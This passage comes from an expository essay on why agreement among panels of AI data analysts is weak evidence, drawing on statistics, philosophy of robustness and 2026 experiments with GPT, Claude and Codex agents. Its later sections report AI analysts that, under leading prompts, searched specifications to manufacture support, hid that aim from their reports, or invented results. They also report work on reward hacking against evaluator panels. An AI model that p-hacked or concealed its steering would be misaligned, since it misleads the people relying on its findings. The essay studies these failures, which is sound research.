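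A single analyst's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, the same as in the earlier example. Two analysts are both wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17, whereas independence would give 0.26² = 0.068. The correlation between their errors is

ρ = (0.17 − 0.068) / (0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 0.53

| Number of analysts | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, with trap questions |
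|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 5 | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 79.9% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 80.0% |

A large panel gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every trap question wrong, so its accuracy levels off at about 80%. Adding analysts lowers accuracy on the trap questions, from 10% for one analyst to about 0.1% for a majority vote of nine.

A large panel splits roughly 90 to 10 on both types of question, so a designer who sees 90% agreement cannot tell whether the question is a trap, and the majority is wrong about one time in five. In a panel of nine, a 5–4 majority is right 74% of the time, no more often than a single analyst. A 6–3 majority is right 79.9% of the time, and a unanimous one 80%. Leave-one-out agreement gives each member of the majority a reward of 0.63 after a 6–3 vote and 1 after a unanimous one, even though the two majorities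 are almost equally likely to be right.

Reorganising the vote doesn't help either. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers in much the same way, with a shared failure that changes every worker's error rate at once. The majority makes the same errors whether the workers send their votes to one supervisor or pass them around a ring. The paper also considers three groups of three, each reporting its own majority. With the trap-question numbers, this arrangement is also right 79.9% of the time.

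Condorcet's theorem requires analysts to be competent and independent at the same time. In this example, the analysts are competent across all questions, with 74% accuracy, but their errors are correlated. Within each type of question their errors are independent, but the analysts are not competent on trap questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this conflict between competence and independence in nearly all realistic decisions. It concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable but that the promise of near-certainty is untenable.

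### Two panels with the same correlation

Every analyst's accuracy and the correlation between every pair are not enough to work out how often the whole panel is wrong together. Suppose two panels of three analysts each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In both panels, every analyst is wrong on 26 questions and every pair is wrong together on 17, so the correlation is 0.53, as with the trap questions.

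| Analysts who are wrong | Questions, panel A | Questions, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 65 |
| Exactly one | 27 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 27 |
| All three | 17 | 8 |

Panels A and B are both unanimous on 73 questions and split two to one on 27, so a reward for agreement would be the same for each. But the majority is right on 83 questions in panel A and on 65 in panel B, and a lone dissenter is always wrong in panel A and always right in panel B.

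*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that for three or more models, individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong. Chen tested 67 models on 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. There was no gap for pairs of models, but it grew with the size of the group.

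Chen's explanation resembles the trap questions. Suppose that a fraction π of problems defeats every model and that on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. All m models are then wrong with probability

π + (1 − π) × aᵐ

As m grows, the second term disappears, so adding models cannot reduce joint failure below π. The size of the gap is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate of joint failure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. It also depends on the correlation measure. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used an unsuitable measure and found a 32-fold gap instead of one of about 2.5-fold.

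Analysts can all be wrong without agreeing on the same wrong answer. A mathematics problem has many wrong answers, and Chen counted any of them as a failure. If a panel's wrong answers vary widely, low agreement will alert the designer. But when the only possible verdicts are "supported" and "not supported", panel members who are all wrong must all give the same verdict.

A single average correlation can also hide differences between situations. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates one correlation for each of the two possible correct answers to the question being voted on, and finds that the two differ for some pairs of models. For example, a panel of AI analysts that leans towards finding effects would share more errors on questions where no effect exists. A designer who tested the panel mostly on questions where an effect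 does exist would underestimate how often the analysts make the same errors.

### What averaging leaves behind

Numerical estimates contain more information than verdicts, but averaging them does not remove a shared error. Suppose that vitamin D has no relation to depression once analysts take time outdoors into account, and that everyone on the panel leaves time outdoors out. This shifts every estimate by −0.04. Each analyst's other choices add an individual error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.03. Then

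estimate = true value + shared bias + individual error

Averaging n estimates reduces the standard deviation of the individual part of the error to 0.03 / √n but does not change the bias. The last column of the table combines both parts into a typical error, the square root of the average squared error.

| Number of analysts | Standard deviation of the average | Shared bias | Typical error of the average |
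|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | −0.04 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.009 | −0.04 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.003 | −0.04 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | −0.04 | 0.040 |

With 100 analysts, a 95% interval based only on their individual errors would run from about −0.046 to −0.034. It would look precise but exclude the true value of zero. Using the median instead of the mean wouldn't help, because the bias shifts every estimate.

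Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the same split for AI judges that give numerical scores. Disagreement among the judges reflects only their individual errors, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from the scores alone. In the vitamin D example, estimates would cluster around −0.04 whether the true value was −0.04 with no bias or zero with a bias of −0.04.

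Telling whether analysts agree because they are right or because they share an error requires an outside reference or an additional assumption about their errors. But any mistake in the reference will look like a mistake by the whole panel. If a designer treats an epidemiologist's estimate as the truth and it is 0.02 too high, every analyst will appear to be 0.02 too low.

### Robustness without independence

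Scientists still routinely rely on agreement between methods. Philosophers of science call a result robust when several different methods detect it, but they have long disagreed about what "different" has to mean. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* traces the debate to the biologist Richard Levins, who recommended studying a problem with several simplified models. Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that each model would be false in its own way, but a result that all of them produced might be true.

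The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed that the methods should fail independently of one another. If they do, and each of n methods fails with probability p, all of them fail with probability pⁿ. For nine analysts who are each wrong 26% of the time, this is about one in 180,000. In the trap-question example, however, all nine analysts are wrong on 7.7% of questions.

Orzack and Sober objected that Levins's procedure rules out independence. Levins wanted the models to differ in their simplifications but share a biological assumption, so a result from one model makes the same result from another more likely. The same objection applies to AI analysts because they share a dataset and a question. In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) defended robustness against later critics who argued that models are rarely independent in the required way. According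 to Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023), some philosophers still think robustness can provide evidence under strict conditions, while others think it proves illusory on closer inspection.

Schupbach thinks we should look for results that each exclude a different explanation, rather than for independent results, and illustrates this with Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first suspected something peculiar to that species, but the pollen of other plants moved too. He then considered a vital force in living matter, but powdered minerals also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Successive experiments were alike in most respects, so a flaw in one could easily have affected the next. They were still valuable because each one excluded a different explanation, until molecular motion in the liquid was the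 only serious candidate left.

On this view, a new method adds support when it can separate the favoured explanation from a rival that earlier results have not excluded. The favoured explanation should lead us to expect the same result again, and the rival a different one. Schupbach also mentions a case in which agreement failed this test. Early electron microscope images showed bag-shaped structures inside bacteria, which biologists called mesosomes. Scientists later found that the structures appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways. More images from samples prepared the same way would have agreed with the earlier ones, but would not have added evidence that mesosomes were real.

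Suppose ten AI analysts find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms. An eleventh copy of the same model, running the same analysis, would not rule out any other explanation. An analyst who adjusts for time outdoors can test whether that explains the association. One who loads the raw data with different software can detect an error in the first tool, and one who uses another wave of the survey can test whether the pattern arose by chance. These three analyses could provide more evidence than a hundred more copies, even if their errors are highly correlated with those of the original ten.

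This is the most convincing account of when agreement should count, but even such agreement can leave a claim doubtful. *Robustness Reexamined* sets out Schupbach's formal conditions, which guarantee that a new result makes the favoured explanation more probable, but not that the explanation is probable overall. Lehtinen reaches a similar conclusion about results derived from models. The method also requires somebody to think of the right rival explanations, and reanalysis cannot rule out some of them. For example, if depressed people go outside less and therefore have less vitamin D, a survey that measured everyone once could show the same link between depression and low vitamin D under every specification.

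Disagreement can be informative for the same reason. Houkes and colleagues note that finding a result to be fragile is sometimes more valuable than finding it to be robust. Suppose nine analysts ignore time outdoors and report an association, while a tenth adjusts for it and reports none. If the adjustment is sound, the tenth analyst has found the panel's most useful result, but leave-one-out agreement gives it zero reward.

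## How alike are the analyses of one model's copies?

The cheapest way to assemble a panel of AI analysts is to run one model many times. The copies share more causes of error than different models do, but they don't all do the same analysis. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs can make different choices early in the analysis and reach different estimates.

Three experiments from 2026 measured how much the analyses of one model's copies differ. Nobody knows the right answers to the questions used, so the experiments compare methods, estimates and verdicts instead of errors. A shared method causes a shared error only if it is a bad method for the question.

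### GPT-5.2 and the futures market

The AI rerun that O'Donovan's slides discuss is *AI "Errors"* by Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the six hypotheses about futures trading that Menkveld and colleagues had given to 164 human teams, and collected results from 158 runs.

The exchange's data are confidential, so Huang and colleagues could not send them to the model. GPT-5.2 received the human teams' instructions, a description of the variables and a few sample records. It then wrote a complete program, which a local computer ran on the real data. If the program crashed or left out a result, the model received the error message and could repair the code, up to eight times. The model never explored the data before choosing a method, whereas a human team could plot a series, notice something odd and change its approach.

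GPT-5.2 may have read about the human study in training. Its instructions were not to use that study, and when Huang and colleagues gave it the first halves of several passages from the study, it could not reproduce the rest. They accept that this does not rule out exposure. But exposure would probably have made the runs more like the human teams, not less.

| Yearly change in | AI median (%) | Human median (%) | AI interquartile range | Human interquartile range |
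|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realized bid-ask spread | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Realized bid-ask spread on client orders | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Market orders as a share of client orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

The runs agreed almost perfectly about clients' share of volume, with at least 80% reporting a yearly fall that rounds to 3.7%. Huang and colleagues describe the AI estimates as generally less dispersed than the human ones, but the interquartile range was smaller for the AI runs on only three of the six questions. The contrast is clearer in the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which was smaller for the AI runs on five questions. On clients' trading revenue, that gap was 11.5 points for the AI runs and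 248.5 for the human teams.

The exception is the question about client market orders, where the AI runs' interquartile range was about five times the human one. This is despite the question being close to simple counting, like the one about client volume.

### The paths the runs took

To find out why the estimates differed, Huang and colleagues used the multiverses that Menkveld and colleagues had built from the main forks in the human analyses. The multiverse for market efficiency has seven forks and 1,440 paths. Huang and colleagues matched each AI run and human team to a path and compared the estimates those paths produce. This comparison leaves out any quirk of an analyst's code that the forks don't cover.

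The table shows some of the choices on market efficiency. A variance ratio compares how much prices vary over long and short intervals. If price changes are unpredictable, the variance grows in proportion to the length of the interval, so a departure from that proportion is a sign of inefficiency.

| Choice | AI runs | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend line | 100% | 36% |
| Average relative changes | 0% | 58% |
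| Trim or otherwise adjust outliers | 0% | 34% |
| Remove the start and end of the trading day | 0% | 24% |
| Analyse the data at daily frequency | 1% | 32% |
| Use a variance ratio | 71% | 63% |
| Compare daily with monthly price movements | 67% | 10% |

The AI runs varied, but only within a small part of the multiverse. Some of the contrast with the human teams may come from how Huang and colleagues recorded the choices. A separate GPT-5.2 process read and classified the AI programs, while the human teams described their own methods in a survey. That difference could blur a few categories, but it is unlikely to explain a split of 158 to 0 on the trend line.

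The exception for client market orders disappears in the multiverse, where the interquartile range is 0.0 for the AI runs and 1.3 for the human teams. The AI runs had made nearly the same listed choices, so their wide spread must have come from details of the code. It may have arisen because the exchange only began to mark market orders in November 2009, though Huang and colleagues do not test this. A program that treated all earlier trades as limit orders would find an enormous increase, and a model that had never looked at the data could easily write such a program.

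GPT-5.2's exclusive use of trend lines may also be specific to that version. Huang and colleagues also ran three older OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and describe their choices as qualitatively similar. But 27% of the 620 runs from all four models averaged relative changes. Since none of those runs came from GPT-5.2, more than a third of the older models' runs must have used that method. A designer who replaced a panel of older models with copies of GPT-5.2 would see more agreement on this choice without learning anything new about the market.

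### Which sign would the reward pay?

On market efficiency, the median multiverse estimate is +3.5% a year for the AI group and −4.8% for the human group. In each group, between 75% and 90% of the estimates have the same sign as their group's median.

Suppose a designer rewards leave-one-out agreement on the direction of the change. In a panel of GPT-5.2 copies, a copy that concluded that efficiency rose would earn at least 0.75, and one that concluded that it fell would earn at most 0.25. In a panel of the human teams, these rewards would be reversed. An AI analyst that reasoned like most of the human teams would therefore earn less in the GPT-5.2 panel.

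The direction also depends on which estimates the designer scores. The AI runs' reported estimates have a median of −0.2%, so at least half of the runs found no rise. Scoring these estimates would reward "rose" and "fell" about equally, with a slight advantage for "fell". Scoring the multiverse estimates of the same 158 runs would heavily reward "rose".

Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from the human distribution, but they do not say which group is right, and they warn that some human choices are debatable. Their main example is the huge negative estimates that human teams got by turning averages of daily relative changes into yearly trends. The AI runs avoided this bias, and Menkveld's summary calls the resulting gap a benevolent error.

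The trend line is therefore probably the safer choice for that decision, but this does not establish that efficiency rose. The positive estimates are also associated with comparing daily and monthly price movements, which is only one way to measure efficiency. Weak human teams do not explain the gap either. The eight teams that scored highest on credentials, reproducibility and peer rating had a median of −4.5%, although that is a very small group.

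### Claude agents with the data in hand

Gao and Xiao (2026) gave AI analysts more freedom in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, the pilot for their later work on the robustness of published studies. They ran 100 agents on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on its Opus 4.6, all in Claude Code, a program that lets a model read files, run code and revise its work after seeing the results. Each agent had ten years of trades and quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and wrote a full research report. Only one of the six questions, on market efficiency, also appeared in the human finance study, so comparisons with the human teams are rough.

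All 150 agents estimated the yearly change by fitting a trend with regression. None averaged relative changes, the human teams' most common method. Gao and Xiao suspect that they encouraged this by asking the agents, in their instructions, for an average change per year and a test against no change.

The instructions probably aren't the whole explanation. In their prompt, Huang and colleagues gave the example of a measure that goes from 1 to 2, which they called a yearly change of +100%. That example fits relative changes better than a trend line, but GPT-5.2 fitted a trend line every time. Two companies' models therefore used the same default under different instructions. Both may have learned it from the same textbooks and code, though neither experiment can test this.

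The Claude agents disagreed far more about what to measure. Asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and 60 in shares. The typical estimate was a rise of 6.1% a year in dollars and a fall of 4.6% in shares. Both can be correct, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points.

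An agreement reward would score this as a dispute about one fact. The next table shows the rewards it would give if every agent's verdict had the sign typical of its measure. The last row comes from a check in which Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models.

| Panel | Measured dollars | Measured shares | Reward for "volume rose" | Reward for "volume fell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
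| 100 Sonnet agents | 50 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50 Opus agents | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| All 150 Claude agents | 90 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 35 Codex agents | 1 | 34 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

An agent rewarded for agreeing with copies of Opus would learn to report that volume rose, while one rewarded for agreeing with copies of Codex would learn to report that it fell. The near-unanimous Codex panel is no more correct than the evenly divided Sonnet panel. The Sonnet panel is arguably more informative, because a reader would see from its split that the question has two meanings.

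Copies of the same model also tended to measure market efficiency the same way. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% used autocorrelation, which shows whether one price change helps to predict the next, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio. A panel of only Opus agents would never have tried autocorrelation. Among the agents who did use it, those who tracked its absolute size found a median change of +1.6% a year, and those who kept its sign found −0.6%.

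Instructions that defined the measure left much less room for dispute. They described the quoted spread as the difference between the best ask and the best bid price, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. The Claude and Codex agents had the same median, −6.2% a year. On this question the copies agreed on the right answer, since the average spread in the raw data fell from about 0.49 to 0.28 basis points (hundredths of a percent) between 2015 and 2024, or roughly 6% a year.

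Gao and Xiao suggest that human researchers may disagree at least as much as AI agents do, because the agents share so much of their training. That is plausible for analytical choices that the question leaves open. It cannot be a general rule, because GPT-5.2's runs disagreed more than the human teams did about client market orders.

### Reviews changed little, examples changed a lot

After the first round, each agent received one written review from Sonnet and one from Opus, and revised its work. Each agent then saw the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest and could revise again. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates after each round.

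| Yearly change in | Working alone | After AI reviews | After top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The reviews left the spread almost unchanged, even though 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point. On market efficiency, 39% moved towards the median and 43% moved away. Each agent had received different criticisms, so their revisions had no common direction. In contrast, the spread of the human finance teams' more extreme estimates had narrowed after reviewers commented on them.

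Every agent had the same five top-rated reports as examples. Four of the five measured price impact, the amount by which trading moves prices, from individual trades. Of the 60 agents that had used a different measure, the Amihud ratio, 58 switched. Among agents that ended up using the same measure of trading volume, the interquartile range fell below a hundredth of a point.

Gao and Xiao attribute this convergence mostly to imitation, and the agents' switches between measures of trading volume are strong evidence for that. Of the top-rated reports, two measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that first used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that first used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure. If the agents had found a good argument for one measure, they should have moved towards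 it rather than in both directions.

The overall spread on volume did not change, but the majority did. Before the agents saw the reports, 90 measured volume in dollars and 60 in shares. Afterwards, 45 used dollars, 88 used shares and 17 counted trades. A vote would have changed from "rose" to "fell", although the data were the same and nobody had identified a mistake.

Imitation could also make the estimates more varied. To measure market efficiency, many agents adopted variance ratios from the top-rated reports, but some kept the sign of the deviation and others used its absolute size. The signed version gave a rise of about 5.5% a year, while the absolute version gave practically no change.

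The interquartile range can also miss a large common shift. In the first round, 1% of the agents made separate allowances for 2020 and 2022 in their volatility regressions. After seeing the top-rated reports, 96% did. Their estimates fell from a median of about 3.1% a year to about 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether they used logarithms, but the interquartile range rose by less than half a percentage point.

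The new method may have been better, since those two years could distort a trend. But AI reviewers had selected the reports, so the agents may have been adopting the reviewers' preferences. The agents converged without being rewarded for agreeing.

### Forty runs on immigration and social policy

The best evidence that copies of one model don't always do the same analysis comes from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. The paper covers 20 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 20 runs of Codex with GPT-5.5, each testing whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The runs used the survey data that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams, and a random sample of 20 of those teams served as the comparison.

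The agents could search the web, install software and choose survey years, countries and statistical models. Each had to write a plan before analysing any data, cover six attitudes towards social policy and end with a verdict. They were also told that an earlier study had found no general effect, and asked whether that result held up.

Claude Code's 20 runs produced 1,058 estimates and Codex's produced 359, while the 20 human teams had produced 342. Codex tried about as many specifications as the human teams and Claude Code tried about three times as many, though more specifications do not necessarily mean more varied methods.

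The study therefore also measured how similar the specifications were. It coded 174 possible decisions, such as including a particular country or control variable, and compared specifications by their Jaccard similarity:

similarity = decisions in both specifications / decisions in at least one

If two specifications each include ten decisions and share seven, their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. The median similarity between two specifications was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, but 0.70 for Codex. So Claude Code's methods were about as varied as the human teams', while Codex's were much more alike.

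Both agents also had defaults that few human teams shared. Every specification from either agent controlled for national income per person, compared with 8% of the human ones. The human specifications also included 32 decisions that neither agent made, including using data from Hungary, Poland and several other eastern European countries, so even agents that try many specifications can leave out the same parts of a multiverse. Similarly, GPT-5.2 and the Claude agents never used relative changes in the finance experiments.

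The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. The 95% confidence interval included zero for 59% of the human estimates, 61% of Codex's and 77% of Claude Code's. On support for government action on jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's distribution of estimates differed detectably from the human one. Claude Code's estimates were more tightly bunched on housing, health and a combined scale of support.

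The verdicts varied less than the methods. Claude Code concluded "supported" in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20. Human teams had reached that verdict in 8 of 72 cases. The instructions mentioned the earlier null result, which may have contributed to this agreement.

### Same estimates, opposite verdicts

The study then repeated the runs with changed prompts. One version told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policy. This changed some of the methods but barely affected the estimates. "Supported" verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases that could easily be due to chance.

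The other version, the confirmatory prompt, told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's "supported" verdicts rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. Its share of significant negative estimates, which favour the hypothesis, rose only from 19% to 26%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Codex's "supported" verdicts rose from 3 to 5, and its estimates did not shift clearly towards the hypothesis either.

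Under leave-one-out agreement, a Claude Code run that concluded "supported" would earn 0.05 with the original prompt and 0.89 with the confirmatory one. The reward for "not supported" would fall from 0.89 to 0.05. A designer who tracked only the level of agreement would miss this reversal, because 18 of the 20 runs agreed with each prompt. A reward based on how close the estimates were to each other would have changed much less.

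The study attributes the flip mainly to missing decision rules. With the original prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans specified in advance what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the confirmatory prompt, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule concluded "supported".

But this cannot be the full explanation, because 18 runs reached that verdict in total, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have reached it too. Some of the rules were lenient. One run reported support because 16 of 18 estimates had the expected sign, whether or not they were significant. A written rule therefore gives little protection if the analyst, rather than the designer, chooses it after reading a leading prompt.

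### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The assignments explain part of the contrast. In the finance experiments, each run had to give one estimate per hypothesis, so it had to choose one analysis path. In the immigration experiment, each run had to cover six attitudes and plan sensitivity analyses, which required many estimates. If Huang and colleagues had asked GPT-5.2 for every reasonable way to measure a trend, it might well have included relative changes.

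How much freedom the agents had probably mattered too. GPT-5.2 wrote its code without exploring the data, the Claude agents in the finance pilot could examine the data closely, and the agents in the immigration experiment could also consult the web. But the experiments used different models and questions too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of freedom. Access to the data was not enough to produce variety in every analytic choice, since all 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's pilot chose trend regression.

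The answer also depends on whether we compare methods, estimates or verdicts. On the immigration question, Claude Code's methods varied more than Codex's, but its estimates were more concentrated around zero. The two panels' verdicts were almost equally uniform. With the original prompt, an agreement reward based on verdicts would have given "not supported" 0.89 in the Claude Code panel and 0.84 in the Codex panel, hardly distinguishing the two panels even though their methods differed considerably. In the finance pilot, by contrast, agents with nearly identical statistical methods reached opposite verdicts because they measured volume in different units.

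An agreement reward gives each run one vote, so the relevant variety is between runs. The immigration study's similarity figures compare individual specifications, including those from the same run, so they do not show how much one run differed from another. Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run. If all 20 runs had tried the same 53 specifications, the collection would look just as varied, but the other 19 runs would have added almost nothing.

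## Do different models, prompts or personas make the analysts independent?

If copies of one model analyse data too much alike, a designer can try to vary the panel, for example by making the models' output more random, giving each analyst different instructions or a different attitude to the hypothesis, or using models from several companies. Any of these might make the analyses more varied. But agreement becomes better evidence only if the analysts also share fewer errors, and a more varied panel can still share as many as before.

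### More spread, same errors

Suppose ten analysts estimate the answers to many questions. On each question, they share one error, perhaps because they all learned the same habits, and each analyst also makes an individual error. The shared errors have a standard deviation of 0.04 across questions, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. The designer then varies the prompts, which raises the standard deviation of the individual errors to 0.05 but doesn't change the shared errors.

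| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two analysts' errors | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Effective votes of the ten analysts | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Typical error of one analyst | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| Typical error of the panel's average | 0.041 | 0.043 |

The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance, so it falls when the unshared part of each analyst's error grows. The panel then appears to gain effective votes even though its average becomes slightly less accurate, because the formula for effective votes compares the panel with one of its own members, and the members have become worse.

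Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit a change only if it both lowers the shared error and improves the combined answer. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 models. Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Each model answered each problem about 350 times. The repeated answers let them separate a model's average error on a problem, which all its copies share, from the variation between its answers.

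The average error accounted for about 91% of the variance in the typical model. Combining thirty answers from one model therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each problem, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried to change the spread of answers. In four models they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The spread more than quadrupled, but the error of the combined answer changed by about 1% at most. Letting the agents see and discuss each other's answers cut the spread by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. The amount of disagreement was therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

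Giving each agent a different template for breaking down the problem looked more promising, reducing the combined error by 4.6% and the shared component by about 10%. A template changes how an agent approaches a problem, so it could plausibly remove a shared error that random wording cannot. But the improvement was no longer statistically significant once Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for the number of prompt changes they tested. They also used fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, and larger models might make better use of different templates.

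### Five attitudes to the same hypothesis

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu tested how much an analyst's conclusions depend on its persona, which here means instructions that give it a particular attitude towards the hypothesis. They ran 4,946 analyses using four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3.

The analysts tested three hypotheses. They tested the first on the red-card data that Silberzahn and colleagues had given to 29 human teams. The second, tested on data from a randomised trial, was that AI assistance makes programmers take longer over their tasks. The third, tested on American election surveys, was that people who watch more television news have policy positions that match their stated ideology more closely. Bertran and colleagues specified what to estimate in each case, so the analysts could not disagree merely because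 some measured dollars and others measured shares, as Gao and Xiao's agents had.

A separate AI auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run. It rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Overall, 67% of runs passed.

| Persona | Instructions | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
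| Standard | Analyse the data neutrally | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the data to support the hypothesis | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive defensible analysis | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Treat support as the overriding goal and keep this out of the report | 57% |

The share of runs that concluded "supported" was higher with the strong confirmation-seeking persona than with the negative one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues do not say whether these figures include the runs that failed the audit.

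Most of the gap came from telling analysts to search for support. Results from the negative and positive personas, which only expressed a belief, differed much less. This resembles the human red-card study, where the teams' prior beliefs did little to explain their results. Giving analysts different opinions may therefore add little variety, and telling them to look for a particular result can add a lot of unwanted variety.

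The audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. It removed more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, often because they had searched through specifications or claimed too much, but 43% of the strong confirmation-seeking runs still passed. The auditor judged each run separately, so it could not correct for the designer's choice of prompts.

The auditor may itself consistently miss certain errors. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rejected 18% of that model's runs, compared with between 26% and 48% of the runs by the other models. But Sonnet may have been the best analyst, and the auditor did not always reject its runs less often. Among the strong confirmation-seeking runs, it rejected 48% of Sonnet's and 32% of Haiku's.

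Whoever writes the prompts can move the consensus. Suppose that negative analysts support a hypothesis 20% of the time and strong confirmation-seekers 86% of the time, a gap as large as the one in the programming trial. On a panel of ten negative analysts, the expected share of "supported" verdicts would be 20%. If the designer turned five of them into strong confirmation-seekers, the expected share would rise to 53%, and the better-rewarded verdict would probably change. The data would be the same, and nobody would have told an analyst to fabricate anything. An equal mix of personas is no more neutral, because the designer still decides which attitudes to include and how strongly to word them.

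### When every analyst gets the same push

The wording of a prompt shared by the whole panel can mislead every analyst at once. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, measured this effect with summaries of statistical results instead of raw data. They wrote four summaries with known correct interpretations and combined each with four kinds of request. A language model wrote 30 reports for each of the sixteen combinations, and an AI judge checked whether each report's factual conclusion departed from the correct one.

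| Results in the summary | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to look for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect caused by a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with plenty of data | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No significant effect, with too little data | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When asked for harsh criticism, the model doubted a real effect in 29 of 30 reports. If a designer recorded those doubts as "not supported", each of the 29 reports would score 0.97 on leave-one-out agreement. With the neutral request, reports giving the correct verdict would have scored 1, so the designer would see almost as much agreement on the wrong verdict as on the right one.

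Most of the reports behind the 100% figure refused to claim a positive effect, even though the user wanted one, so their error was not flattery. They treated the result as good evidence of no effect, when the sample was too small to settle the question. Balani and Panda attribute nearly all the factual errors to this combination and the one at 97%, but the combination at 70% in the table accounts for about a quarter of them.

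The request never changed the model's conclusion about the confounded result. That is encouraging, but the summary already showed that the result had failed a robustness check. An AI analyst with raw data would first have to think of the confounder and test for it.

Agents that run their own analyses can also yield to a user's wishes. Balani and Panda describe *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, in which Asher and colleagues had two coding agents reanalyse four published datasets with null or nearly null results. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them misconduct. But when a prompt described searching through specifications as a way to report uncertainty, they searched systematically and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the research design left more room for choice.

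Using different models can help expose this kind of pressure if the models respond to it differently. In the immigration experiment, the confirmatory prompt moved most of Claude Code's verdicts to "supported" but barely affected Codex's. A designer who pooled both sets of runs would have seen 23 "supported" verdicts and 17 "not supported" instead of near-unanimity, and would have had reason to examine the prompt.

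### Models from different companies

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, recommend running any data analysis with models from at least two providers. They asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to analyse twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine the yearly files, identify reappointments, and test whether a department's reappointment rate was related to its number of appointments. They ran each model ten times with every combination of two prompting methods and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

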